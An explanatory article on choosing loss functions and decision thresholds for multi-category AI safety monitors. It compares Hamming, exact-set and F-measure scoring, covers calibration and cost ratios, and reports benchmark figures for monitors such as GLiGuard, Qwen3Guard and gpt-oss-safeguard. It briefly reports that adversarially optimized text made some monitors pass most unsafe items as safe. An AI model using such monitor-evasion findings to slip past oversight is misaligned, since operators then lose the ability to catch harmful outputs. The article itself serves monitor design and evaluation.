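# Which loss a multi-category AI safety monitor should optimize: Hamming, exact-set or F-measure

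## What a multi-category monitor decides and how its mistakes are counted

A safety monitor is a model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and reports whether they contain anything harmful. Companies run monitors alongside their public language models, and Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call it a necessity to check every input and output in real time. Many monitors also name the kind of harm, choosing from a list of categories such as violence, self-harm or privacy violation. More than one category may apply. For example, a message asking how to bomb a polling station involves violence, weapons and extremism. Machine-learning researchers call finding every category that applies *multi-label classification*, as opposed to the more familiar task in which exactly one category is correct.

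The category matters because different harms need different handling. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) lists routing and auditing among the uses of fine-grained categories, beyond deciding whether content is safe. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. A slower model then classifies outputs using a detailed taxonomy, and the result determines how the system responds. A monitor in such a system can correctly flag an output as unsafe but trigger the wrong response by assigning the wrong category.

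### Three ways to build the output

The most direct design gives every category its own score. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind, built at the company Fastino Labs. It has 14 harm categories, from violence and weapons to copyright violation, with an "other" category for anything else. The model processes the category names and the text as one sequence, in a single pass, and produces a vector of numbers for each category. A small network, shared by all categories, turns each vector into a score. A sigmoid function then maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a probability. The scores need not add up to 1, because several harms can be present together.

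The monitor's outputs are separate in that each number is for a single category, never a combination, even though each category's vector draws on the whole text and on the names of all the other categories.

The main advantage of this design is speed. GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, while the monitors that Zaratiana and colleagues compared it with have 7 to 27 billion. It took 26 milliseconds to process a short text, compared with 426 for an 8-billion-parameter monitor. The design can also handle long lists of harms. Stepanov and Smechov trained their Opir models on a taxonomy of 996 categories at three levels of detail.

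A monitor can instead ask a separate question about each policy. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether a text violates a single safety policy, such as the one against hate speech. The prompt contains the text and the policy, and the answer has to begin with "Yes" or "No". In its tests, the team divided the model's probability for "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" and used the result as the probability of a violation. Six harm types take six questions, and the team used the highest of the six probabilities for an overall verdict. Wu and Wei used the same form of question in one of their datasets, which pairs a piece of content with a policy clause it violates and then with one it does not.

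Like GLiGuard, this process produces one number per category, but the model answers each question without seeing the other policies.

In the remaining design, the monitor writes out a list. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks the behavior of AI agents. It receives a policy of between 1 and 100 rules and a record of what the agent did. It then writes a short analysis, followed by the identifiers of the violated rules in the order in which the policy lists them, or "NR" if there are none. The monitor trained in *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) writes only "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated policies. Meta's Llama Guard 2 also lists the violated categories after its safe-or-unsafe verdict, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Such a list is a finished decision about all the categories together, with no probability attached to any of them.

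How often more than one category applies depends heavily on the data and on how finely the taxonomy divides harms. Of the 4,500 test items in *ShieldGemma*, human raters found 2,671 benign, which leaves 1,829 harmful ones, and 141 of those, about one in thirteen, carried several harms. The training mixture of Li and colleagues averages 0.63 violations per record with 54.5% of records unsafe, or roughly 1.16 violations per unsafe record. Items with several harms are a minority in both collections, but the method of counting mistakes matters most for them.

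### Label sets and their probabilities

The *label set* of an item is the set of all categories that apply to it, possibly none. For calculation, we write it as a row of zeros and ones, y = (y₁, …, yₘ), where m is the number of categories and yᵢ is 1 if category i applies. There are 2ᵐ possible label sets, so GLiGuard's 14 harm categories give 16,384.

Even a perfect reader could not always be certain which label set is the true one, because a text may be ambiguous or lack the context that would settle it. Zaratiana and colleagues found benchmark items such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had marked unsafe because of the conversation around it. Someone who sees only that fragment can only assign probabilities to the possible label sets.

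Those probabilities come in two kinds. A *joint probability*, P(y | x), is the probability that the complete label set is y, given that the item reads x. A *marginal probability* is the probability that one category applies, whatever the others do. To get it, one adds up the joint probabilities of all the label sets that contain the category:

P(yᵢ = 1 | x) = the sum of P(y | x) over all y with yᵢ = 1

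Joint probabilities determine the marginal ones, but not the other way round. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, give an example with two labels, each with a marginal probability of 0.90. In one version, both labels apply with probability 0.81, exactly one with probability 0.18, and neither with probability 0.01. In another, both apply with probability 0.90 and neither with probability 0.10. A monitor that outputs only one score per category would give each label 0.90 in both versions.

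What separates the two versions is dependence. Categories are *conditionally independent* if, for a given item, the joint probability of every label set is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x) × … × P(yₘ | x)

If the equation fails, the categories are conditionally dependent, meaning that even after someone has read the item, learning that one category applies changes the odds of another. *Unconditional* dependence is the corresponding relation across all items, before anyone has read a particular one. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues, 2020) describes unconditional dependence as global and conditional dependence as local to a single input.

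Two categories can be correlated across all traffic yet independent once the monitor has read the message. Suppose a service receives equal numbers of two types of message. In messages about attacks, violence and weapons each apply with probability 0.9, and in everyday chatter each applies with probability 0.1. Within each type, the two categories are independent. Across all traffic, each category applies to half the messages, so if they were unrelated they would occur together in 25% of messages. They actually do so in 41% (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01), which means they are correlated. But once the monitor can tell which type of message it has read, knowing that weapons applies doesn't help it predict whether violence does, because the correlation comes entirely from the message's topic.

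The opposite can also happen. Dembczyński and colleagues construct a case with one yes-or-no feature and two labels. When the feature is absent, the labels are either both present or both missing, with equal probability. When the feature is present, exactly one label is present, and each is equally likely. Over all inputs, the four combinations are equally common, so the labels look unrelated, but for any single input, one label determines the other.

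A table showing that two harms often appear together in the training data is evidence of unconditional dependence. It does not establish whether the harms remain linked once the monitor has read a particular message, and the best report for that message depends on whether they do.

### Target loss, training loss, decision rule

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a mistake is. The *target loss* is the one the operator ultimately uses to judge the monitor. The *training loss* is the one the learning procedure minimizes. It may differ from the target loss, often because the target loss changes in jumps and is hard to minimize directly. The *decision rule* turns the trained model's probabilities into reported categories. Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* that most multi-label methods first compile information about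 how likely the labels are and then make a prediction from it.

GLiGuard shows how much a monitor's training loss, decision rule and evaluation score can differ. Its training loss for harm categories is binary cross-entropy, which penalizes each category separately by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Its decision rule reports every category with a score of at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring label if no score reaches 0.5. The labels include "benign", so this fallback should do no damage in most harmless cases, but it also reports a harm with a score of 0.4 if every other label scores lower. A further rule then changes the overall verdict to "unsafe" if any harm category is reported. Zaratiana and colleagues evaluated the result by F1 on that overall verdict, which doesn't measure whether the monitor named the right harm.

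The decision rule alone affected GLiGuard's scores. Adding the harm-category override to its plain safe-or-unsafe classifier, without retraining, raised average F1 on five sets of prompts from 87.0 to 87.7. The score rose by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of unambiguously dangerous prompts, but fell by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The override can only add alarms, so the drop must have come from false alarms. Average F1 on model responses did not change.

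The evidence for the categories is weaker. The team had GPT-4.1 assign one harm category to each unsafe training item, so a model that can report several harms learned from examples that were mostly labeled with one.

Feng and colleagues combined losses differently when training AdaGuard. They first trained it to assign high probability to each token of the reference text, with four times the usual weight on the verdict. They then used reinforcement learning, which gave the full reward of 1 for an exactly correct list and a smaller reward for a partly correct one, depending on its overlap with the right list. The 89.3% accuracy in their abstract, for the 4-billion-parameter version, covers only whether the monitor detected a violation at all.

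Once the target loss is fixed, there is a standard for what the monitor ought to report. The *Bayes-optimal decision* is the report with the lowest expected loss, given correct probabilities:

h* = the report h that minimizes the sum over all y of P(y | x) × L(y, h)

Here h is a row of zeros and ones like y, with a 1 for each category that the monitor reports, and L is the target loss. The Bayes-optimal report is the one with the lowest average loss over all the label sets that might be true, weighted by their probabilities. A report is Bayes-optimal only for a particular loss, so a monitor with flawless probabilities can still give the wrong report if its decision rule belongs to a different loss. In *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) distinguish this error from the better-known one of training on a convenient substitute for the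 target loss. They take a trained probabilistic model as given and analyze how much worse the results are when the decision rule optimizes the wrong quantity.

### Three ways to count

*Hamming loss* is the share of categories that the monitor decided wrongly:

Hamming loss = (number of categories i with yᵢ ≠ hᵢ) / m

A missed harm and a false alarm cost the same, and each category counts for 1/m.

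*Subset loss* looks only at the set as a whole:

Subset loss = 0 if h = y, and 1 otherwise

Exact-set loss penalizes an item equally whether one category is wrong or ten. Many evaluations report its complement, the share of items with a completely correct set, which *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) calls exact match or subset accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* uses this measure, giving a model credit for a text only if it is right under every policy supplied.

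The *F-measure*, also called F1, looks at the harms and ignores the categories that are correctly absent. It combines *precision*, the share of reported categories that apply, with *recall*, the share of applicable categories that the monitor reported. The F-measure is their harmonic mean, which works out as:

F = 2 × (number of categories both true and reported) / (number true + number reported)

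A higher F is better, so the loss is 1 − F. For a harmless message with an empty report, F is 0/0, which Waegeman and colleagues define as 1, a perfect score. This convention matters a lot for safety monitors because most of the messages they check are presumably harmless.

This F-measure compares two label sets for a single item and is then averaged over items. Researchers also compute F1 for each category across a whole test set and average over categories (macro-averaging), or pool all the decisions and compute it once (micro-averaging). GLiGuard's F1 scores are a fourth kind, computed on the two-way verdict of safe or unsafe. Waegeman and colleagues warn that a method tuned for one version usually does less well on another.

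Suppose there are three categories (violence, weapons and extremism). The table shows what different reports would score on two messages.

| True label set | Report | Hamming loss | Subset loss | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violence, weapons | none | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| violence, weapons | violence | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| violence, weapons | violence, weapons | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| violence, weapons | all three | 1/3 | 1 | 4/5 |
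| none | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| none | violence | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| none | all three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the harmful message, Hamming loss penalizes leaving out weapons and adding extremism equally, while the F-measure penalizes the addition less. On the harmless message, Hamming loss rises with each false category, but the F-measure drops to 0 at the first one and stays there. A monitor that wrongly flags one category therefore has the same F-measure as one that flags every category on the list.

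### A worked message

Now let the true label set be uncertain. Take a message that might be banter about a video game or might be a real plan, and suppose that the correct probabilities, after a full reading of the text, are these:

| Label set | Probability | Violence | Weapons | Extremism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no harm | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| violence and weapons | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | – |
| violence and extremism | 0.21 | 0.21 | – | 0.21 |
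| all three | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| **Marginal probability** | | **0.60** | **0.39** | **0.39** |

The other four sets, such as weapons alone, have probability 0. Adding up each column gives marginal probabilities of 0.60 for violence and 0.39 each for weapons and extremism.

The categories are conditionally dependent. If they were independent, the probability of no harm would be 0.40 × 0.61 × 0.61, or about 0.15. It is actually 0.40, the same as the probability of no violence, because weapons and extremism never appear here without violence.

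The best report on this message is different under each of the three measures, even though the text and the probabilities stay the same. Reporting violence alone gives the lowest expected Hamming loss, reporting nothing gives the lowest expected subset loss, and reporting all three harms gives the highest expected F-measure.

Dembczyński and colleagues proved that Hamming loss and subset loss have the same optimal report if the categories are conditionally independent, or if a single label set has a probability of at least 0.5. The worked message meets neither condition, and its most likely label set has a probability of only 0.40. When a text has one clearly dominant reading, a well-calibrated monitor gives the same report under either loss, so the reports can differ only on messages that remain ambiguous after a careful reading.

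## The case for deciding each category separately

Suppose a service shows the user a crisis line when the monitor reports self-harm, and sends the message to a security team when it reports weapons. A wrong decision about self-harm then does the same damage whatever the monitor decides about weapons, so the total damage is the sum over the separate mistakes. Hamming loss adds up mistakes in the same way, which makes the best report easy to find, even when a message is ambiguous and its categories depend on each other.

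### Why one probability per category is enough

Let pᵢ be the marginal probability of category i. Hamming loss is an average over the m categories, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values:

expected Hamming loss = (1/m) × the sum over all i of P(yᵢ ≠ hᵢ | x)

Each term concerns one category. If the monitor reports category i, the term is the probability of a false alarm, 1 − pᵢ. If the monitor leaves it out, the term is the probability of a miss, pᵢ. The decision about one category doesn't change any other category's term, so the total is lowest when each term is as small as possible. The monitor should therefore report category i if pᵢ is above 1/2 and leave it out if pᵢ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, both choices give the same total.

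The proof does not require the categories to be independent, and Nguyen and colleagues state the rule for both dependent and independent labels. Dependence changes only how the mistakes cluster. For the earlier pair of labels, each with a marginal probability of 0.90, reporting both gives an expected Hamming loss of 0.10 whether the labels are independent or always occur together. Mistakes mostly occur one at a time when the labels are independent, but always in pairs when the labels occur together.

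In the worked message, only violence has a marginal probability above 1/2, so the rule reports violence alone. The expected Hamming loss of that report is (0.40 + 0.39 + 0.39) / 3, or about 0.393, compared with 0.460 for an empty report and 0.540 for a report of all three harms.

Yet violence alone has probability zero as a label set, because in this message violence never appears without weapons or extremism. A report of violence alone is therefore certain to contain a mistake, but it still has the lowest average number of mistakes. It makes one mistake with probability 0.82 and two with probability 0.18, for an average of 1.18. An empty report is correct with probability 0.40 but otherwise misses two or three harms, so it averages 1.38. If each category triggers its own action, the report with the lower average is better. An operator who needs the report to be a possible description of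 the whole message needs to optimize a different loss.

The same reasoning applies to training. Dembczyński and colleagues conclude that one can train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each category, a method called *binary relevance*. This holds in principle, but *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* points out that models that link the categories often do better in practice. Dembczyński and colleagues also prove that sorting the categories by marginal probability gives the ranking with the fewest expected errors, where an error is an absent category ranked above a present one. The same probabilities can therefore determine which harm a human reviewer looks at first.

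### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The equal costs in plain Hamming loss are rarely realistic for safety. Suppose that a false alarm costs a and a miss costs b. Reporting a category with probability p then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × b. Reporting is cheaper when

p > a / (a + b)

Each category can have its own costs a and b. The proof still works because the total cost is still the sum of the categories' costs. The decision for each category depends on a and b only through their ratio.

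This formula is standard when two kinds of error are not equally bad. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives it for the allocation of donated kidneys. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stresses that the best decision may go against the more probable answer. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Each cost in the formula must measure how much worse a wrong decision is than the right one. If reviewers spend time on correct alarms, that time reduces b, because a miss takes no review time.

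For the worked message, the cost ratio alone changes the report:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 | none |
| 1 | 1/2 | violence |
| 5 | 1/6 | violence, weapons, extremism |

If a miss counts as much as five false alarms, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 1.62 for reporting all three harms, 4.30 for reporting violence alone and 6.90 for reporting nothing. Weapons and extremism become worth reporting once a miss counts about 1.6 times as much as a false alarm.

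These are also the three reports that subset loss, Hamming loss and the F-measure favor on this message. An operator who would rather see all three harms than violence alone may consider misses worse than false alarms, which is no reason to stop counting errors by category. But no fixed weights on misses and false alarms reproduce the other measures' choices on every message, because those choices depend on more than the marginal probabilities. Waegeman and colleagues proved that decisions optimal for Hamming loss can fall as much as 0.5 short of the best expected F-measure.

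### What separate decisions allow

An operator can set a stricter standard for a more serious harm. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that the Singapore government runs on its own AI platform. A ready-made OpenAI model converts each text into a list of numbers, which a small network uses to score six harm categories. The network can give two probabilities for a category, one for each level of severity. For hate, Level 1 covers discriminatory statements and Level 2 covers hate speech. An operator could set the threshold at 1/2 for Level 1 and 1/6 for Level 2.

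Separate thresholds can produce contradictory labels. A text with a probability of 0.30 for Level 1 (discriminatory statement) and 0.20 for Level 2 (hate speech) would be labeled Level 2 but not Level 1, although Level 2 implies Level 1. The operator can fix this with a rule that assigns Level 1 whenever Level 2 is assigned. Tan and colleagues found a related conflict in their own monitor, whose separate safe-or-unsafe output disagreed with the category scores on about 4% of examples.

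Setting thresholds by severity also requires training data with severity labels, which are hard to produce. *FlexGuard* (2026) defines five tiers of severity in each of seven categories. A language model proposed the labels, and human annotators agreed with it on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses.

Deciding each category separately also lets an operator audit each one separately. *BELLS-O* (2026) measures how often monitors flag harmful exchanges, using 100 exchanges per category. OpenAI's omni-moderation flagged 90% of those in the cyber category but only 46% of those about privacy. An operator can lower the privacy threshold without changing any cyber decisions, but only if the monitor gives each category its own score instead of just writing out a list.

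A new category is easiest to add when each category has its own classifier or, as in ShieldGemma, its own question. The new category then needs only its own examples, and earlier audits of the other categories remain valid. Monitors whose categories share more components lose part of this advantage. GLiGuard processes all the category names together, so adding one can shift the scores of the others. Tan and colleagues train their category outputs jointly, so adding one would mean retraining the network. Retraining takes under two minutes, but the old categories would need a new audit. In a pilot, training the small network took 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a data-center GPU. The small network had a slightly higher F1 on the team's own test set (82.9 against 82.1) and a lower one on a benchmark of Singaporean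 English (85.8 against 89.8).

Finally, the monitor can hand a single category to a person and decide the rest itself. *Reliable Multi-label Classification* (2019) analyzes predictors that may abstain on some labels. Under Hamming loss, the best labels to leave open are those with probabilities closest to 1/2. In the worked message, violence is the closest by a small margin, at 0.60, even though it is the only harm the monitor would otherwise report.

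### The problem of rare harms

The main objection to Hamming loss is that a useless monitor can score very well on it. Suppose a monitor has 14 categories, as GLiGuard does, and one of them applies to 1 message in 1,000. The monitor never reports that category but is otherwise perfect. In 1,000 messages it makes 14,000 category decisions and gets one wrong, so its Hamming loss is about 0.00007 even though it misses every case of the rare harm. If all 14 categories were that rare and the monitor never reported anything, its Hamming loss would still be only 0.001.

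When misses and false alarms count equally, a useful detector can score worse than a monitor that never reports the category. If 1,000 of a million messages contain a rare harm, a detector that finds 900 of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other messages makes 100 misses and 9,990 false alarms, a total of 10,090 mistakes. A monitor that never reports the harm makes 1,000 mistakes.

The reply is to weight each mistake by how bad it is. The detector has the lower weighted loss once a miss is worse than 9,990 / 900, or about 11, false alarms. If the harm is a planned attack and a false alarm takes a minute of a reviewer's time, the true ratio is far above 11 and the weighted loss favors the detector. If the harm is mild, silence may be the better policy, because the detector raises about 11 false alarms for each case it finds.

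Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, applies the same arithmetic to real models. Hu writes the average cost per message as

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of harmful messages and λ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. With equal costs and at most 5% harmful content, the cheapest model was OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose language model that missed 54% of harmful items. When a miss cost ten times as much, models with lower miss rates did better. An operator who leaves λ at 1 has therefore chosen a cost ratio too, and on rare harms that choice rewards monitors for staying silent.

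### Whether the scores are real probabilities

A threshold of 1/6 works as intended only if the scores are *calibrated*. For example, 20% of messages that score 0.2 for weapons should actually involve weapons. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that, with calibrated scores, the cost-based threshold gives the highest expected benefit of any rule that uses only the score.

If an operator never changes the threshold, the score needs to be accurate only at that threshold, because higher and lower scores need only be in the right order, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains. If the costs or the frequency of harm change, the score must be calibrated over its whole range.

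Hu tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated safety monitors on items from seven benchmarks; about half the items were harmful. Hu measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with errors from 0.126 to 0.368. The dedicated monitors averaged 0.13 on benchmarks with no documented overlap with their training data, better than the general-purpose average of 0.205 but still a gap of 13 percentage points.

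*Temperature scaling* divides a model's log-odds by a single number, the temperature, which is fitted on labeled examples. It reduced Hu's calibration errors for the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No verdicts changed, because the threshold was 1/2 and dividing log-odds never moves a score across 1/2. At other thresholds the correction can change decisions. For example, a temperature of 3 raises an overconfident model's score of 0.05 to 0.27. With a threshold of 1/6, the operator would dismiss the raw score and act on the corrected one.

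A monitor can also rank messages well and still have misleading scores. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their LLaDA-Guard with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, among others. On a set of real chatbot prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones (89.8 against 84.5 on a 100-point scale). But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 68.9, against 77.6 for LLaDA-Guard. Its average calibration error was also larger, at 0.138 against 0.088. A monitor like this may need a different threshold or recalibration more than further training.

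Developers often train and test monitors on data in which half the items are harmful, but any one harm may be very rare in real traffic. Elkan gives a correction for this difference, which assumes that harmful and harmless messages each look the same in both settings. It multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 messages, a score of 0.9 that is accurate on balanced data corresponds to a probability of only about 0.009. Without the correction, an operator with a threshold of 1/6 would act on a message that is more than 99% likely to be harmless.

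Extreme thresholds are the least reliable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines systems that either act automatically or ask for human review, and measures losses in reviews. When a wrong action counted as ten reviews, the threshold calculated from that ratio was 0.9, and temperature scaling reduced one model's loss at that threshold from 0.99 to 0.79 per item. When a wrong action counted as 100 reviews, temperature scaling raised another model's loss from 0.83 to 1.01, because a single temperature may not fit the far end of the confidence scale. Choosing the threshold by trial on labeled data was also unreliable, because there were so few errors to fit it to. In one case this gave a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the calculated threshold.

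Those measurements all concern a single verdict per item. Setting a threshold for each category requires calibrating each category, and the data for that are scarce. A random sample of 10,000 messages contains only about ten cases of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 messages. Categories are also harder to predict than the overall verdict. The seven moderation systems that Tan and colleagues compared scored only between 30% and 70% on individual categories. The difficulty of calibrating each category is the most serious practical weakness of separate decisions, although it affects every rule that relies on estimated probabilities.

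### Monitors that tolerate misses

If misses do more harm than false alarms, monitors should err toward flagging content. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *POLY-GUARD* that, on average, monitors err toward not flagging it. The team collected more than 150 safety policies from eight domains, including social media, finance and law, and extracted over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories. They had language models with few safety restrictions write texts that broke a given rule, and had each text rewritten as a safe one on the same topic. The resulting benchmark has over 100,000 items, divided evenly between safe and unsafe.

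On social media, the 19 monitors that Kang and colleagues tested had an average precision of 0.701 and an average recall of 0.479, so on average they missed more than half of the unsafe items. A monitor with as many false alarms as misses would have equal precision and recall. Kang and colleagues conclude that monitors trade more misses for fewer false alarms, as if a false alarm were the worse mistake.

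Individual monitors differ widely from the averages. On messaging platforms, WildGuard caught 85.1% of unsafe items, while MD-Judge 1 caught only 1.2%. WildGuard's F1 of 76.0 implies a precision of about 69%, well below its recall, so it produces more false alarms than misses. The same is true of the smaller Granite Guardian, which has a recall of 81.6% and an implied precision of about 63%. Misses outweigh false alarms overall partly because some monitors flag almost nothing.

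Performance also varied by category. On rules for Instagram, average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The average score of Meta's Llama Guard rose from 0.294 in its first version to 0.605 in its fourth, but its hate speech score fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions. An operator who looked only at the average when upgrading would have missed the decline in hate speech detection.

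Lower thresholds would fix only some of the misses. Kang and colleagues note that many commercial monitors, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, do not give users an explicit score, so users have no threshold to adjust. Other misses occur because the monitor has no category for the harm. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items in Hu's tests, which used a version that covers only four types of harm. A threshold calibrated on ordinary messages also offers little protection against text that an attacker has optimized to receive a low score. Kang and colleagues added adversarial text to unsafe items that five leading monitors had all caught. The larger Granite Guardian then passed 92.8% of them as safe, and WildGuard passed 19.8%.

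Some newer monitors miss much less. In *BELLS-O*, Qwen3Guard's strict setting flagged at least 85% of harmful exchanges in each of the eleven categories. But Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version also flagged about 20% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

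## The case for getting the whole set right

Adding up mistakes category by category makes sense when each category triggers its own action, but in some systems the combination of categories determines the action. Suppose a service shows a crisis line if a message involves only self-harm and suspends the account if it involves only violence, but sends a message with both to a person who can call the emergency services. If the monitor detects the self-harm but misses the violence, the user sees a crisis line and nobody calls the emergency services.

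A legal duty can also depend on a combination of categories. If an operator must notify the police when a message combines weapons with extremism, a monitor that reports only weapons won't trigger the notification. Audit records also need complete sets, because anyone who later counts how often two harms occurred together will undercount if some records lack one of them.

Subset loss also counts a misunderstanding once, even when it produces more than one wrong label. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains safety policies in which some rules depend on others. In one example, a chatbot advises a user about a named person's social-media posts without adding that this is not legal advice. That would normally break a rule, but the user faces a deadline, so an exception waives the rule and instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve.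 The chatbot doesn't, so it breaks the exception. A monitor that overlooks the exception reports the wrong rule and misses the right one, which Hamming loss counts as two mistakes and subset loss counts as one wrong set.

### The most probable set

The expected subset loss of a report h is the probability that h is not the true set:

expected subset loss = 1 − P(h | x)

The monitor should therefore report the label set with the highest joint probability, which statisticians call the *joint mode*. Unlike the best report under Hamming loss, the joint mode is always a set that can occur.

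Marginal probabilities alone generally don't determine which set is most probable. If the categories in the worked message had the same marginals but were conditionally independent, the most probable set would be violence alone, at 0.60 × 0.61 × 0.61, or about 0.22. With the actual dependence, the most probable set is "no harm", at 0.40.

Under conditional independence, the marginals are enough to find the most probable set, because the product is largest when each category takes its more probable value. They are also enough when the monitor is nearly certain. Dembczyński and colleagues proved that the expected subset loss is never more than m times the expected Hamming loss, and that product is the expected number of wrong categories. If a report contains fewer than 0.5 mistakes on average, it therefore has a probability above 0.5 of being the true set, and no other set can be more probable.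 An operator can check this by adding up the probabilities of a wrong decision in each category. For the worked message the sum is 1.18, so the check can't show whether the marginals give the most probable set.

A decision rule that minimizes one loss can do badly on another. Dembczyński and colleagues showed that the best report for Hamming loss can have an expected subset loss almost 0.5 above the minimum. Conversely, the best report for subset loss can have an expected Hamming loss almost (m − 2)/(m + 2) above the minimum, which is 0.75 for 14 categories. On the worked message, reporting violence alone has a lower expected Hamming loss than the empty report, but its expected subset loss is 1, compared with 0.60 for the empty report.

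The conflict also appeared when Dembczyński and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated data in which the most probable label set differed from the set formed by taking the most probable value of each label. Methods that learned each label separately had the lowest Hamming loss, while *label powerset*, which treats every label set as its own class, had the lowest subset loss.

### Why the best report can be "no harm"

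On the worked message, the best report under subset loss is empty, even though some harm is present with probability 0.60, because that probability is split among three label sets, none of them more likely than the empty set. Hüllermeier and colleagues give a more extreme example with three labels. The probability that no label applies is 1/4, and each of the three pairs has probability 3/16, as does the set of all three labels. At least two labels apply with probability 3/4, yet the best report under subset loss is still empty. Under Hamming loss, the best report is all three labels.

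A monitor that optimizes exact-set loss reports the most probable label set, which can be "no harm" even when the text is probably harmful. This is a serious problem for a safety monitor, and finer taxonomies make it worse. Suppose a text is harmful with probability 0.90. If there is only one possible harmful label set, the monitor reports it. If the 0.90 is split equally among ten harmful label sets, each has probability 0.09, so the monitor reports "no harm", which has probability 0.10. An operator who divides one category into ten could therefore stop the monitor from flagging ambiguous messages, even though neither the messages nor the monitor's ability to recognize harm has changed.

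The empty report can still be the right choice. Suppose each harmful label set goes to a different specialist team, and sending a message to the wrong team does as much damage as sending it to nobody. For the worked message, "no harm" has a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 21% for the best alternative. The empty report is also the right choice for an audit record meant only to match the true set as often as possible, if a separate alarm handles urgent cases.

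If missing harm altogether is worse than naming the wrong harms, the operator can penalize it more heavily. Suppose a wrong "no harm" report has a loss of c and any other wrong set has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 0.60 × c for the empty report and 0.79 for reporting violence and weapons, so the empty report is best only if c is below about 1.3.

The operator can also count wrong responses instead of wrong sets. If all three harmful sets in the worked message go to the same team, that team is the right destination with probability 0.60, so the message should go there. If only the two sets that include weapons share a team, that team is right with probability 0.39, and "no harm" is still slightly more likely. Plain subset loss reflects how much each error matters to the operator only when every label set has its own response and all wrong responses are equally bad.

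### OpenAI's multi-policy test

OpenAI used exact-set scoring to evaluate gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that it released in October 2025. A developer gives the model a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. In the internal test described in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models received several policies at once, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy.

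The comparison included the original gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained further to make the safeguard versions; gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model; and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool for the same job. OpenAI also measured F1 on two public datasets: a moderation set it released in 2022 and ToxicChat, which contains user queries to an open-source chatbot.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
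|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The exact-set scores are much lower than the F1 scores and vary much more. Multi-policy accuracy spans 20 points, while F1 on the 2022 set spans about 4. The safeguard training raised the larger model's multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points but its F1 scores by only about 2.5 points. An operator who looked only at F1 could have concluded that the training made little difference. However, the tests used different texts and policies, so the scoring method may not explain all of the difference between the two measures.

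Exact-match accuracy also falls as the number of policies grows. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so these numbers are only illustrative. If a model were right on each of ten policies with probability 92.6%, independently of the others, it would be right on all ten with probability 0.926¹⁰, or about 46%, which is close to the larger safeguard model's score. With the same accuracy per policy, exact-match accuracy would be 68% for five policies and 21% for twenty.

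Real mistakes probably cluster in difficult texts, which makes the conversion less certain. Dembczyński and colleagues proved bounds that hold for any pattern of mistakes. With ten policies and an exact-match score of 46.3%, the average accuracy per policy could be anywhere from 46.3% to 94.6%.

### Newer tests with longer policies

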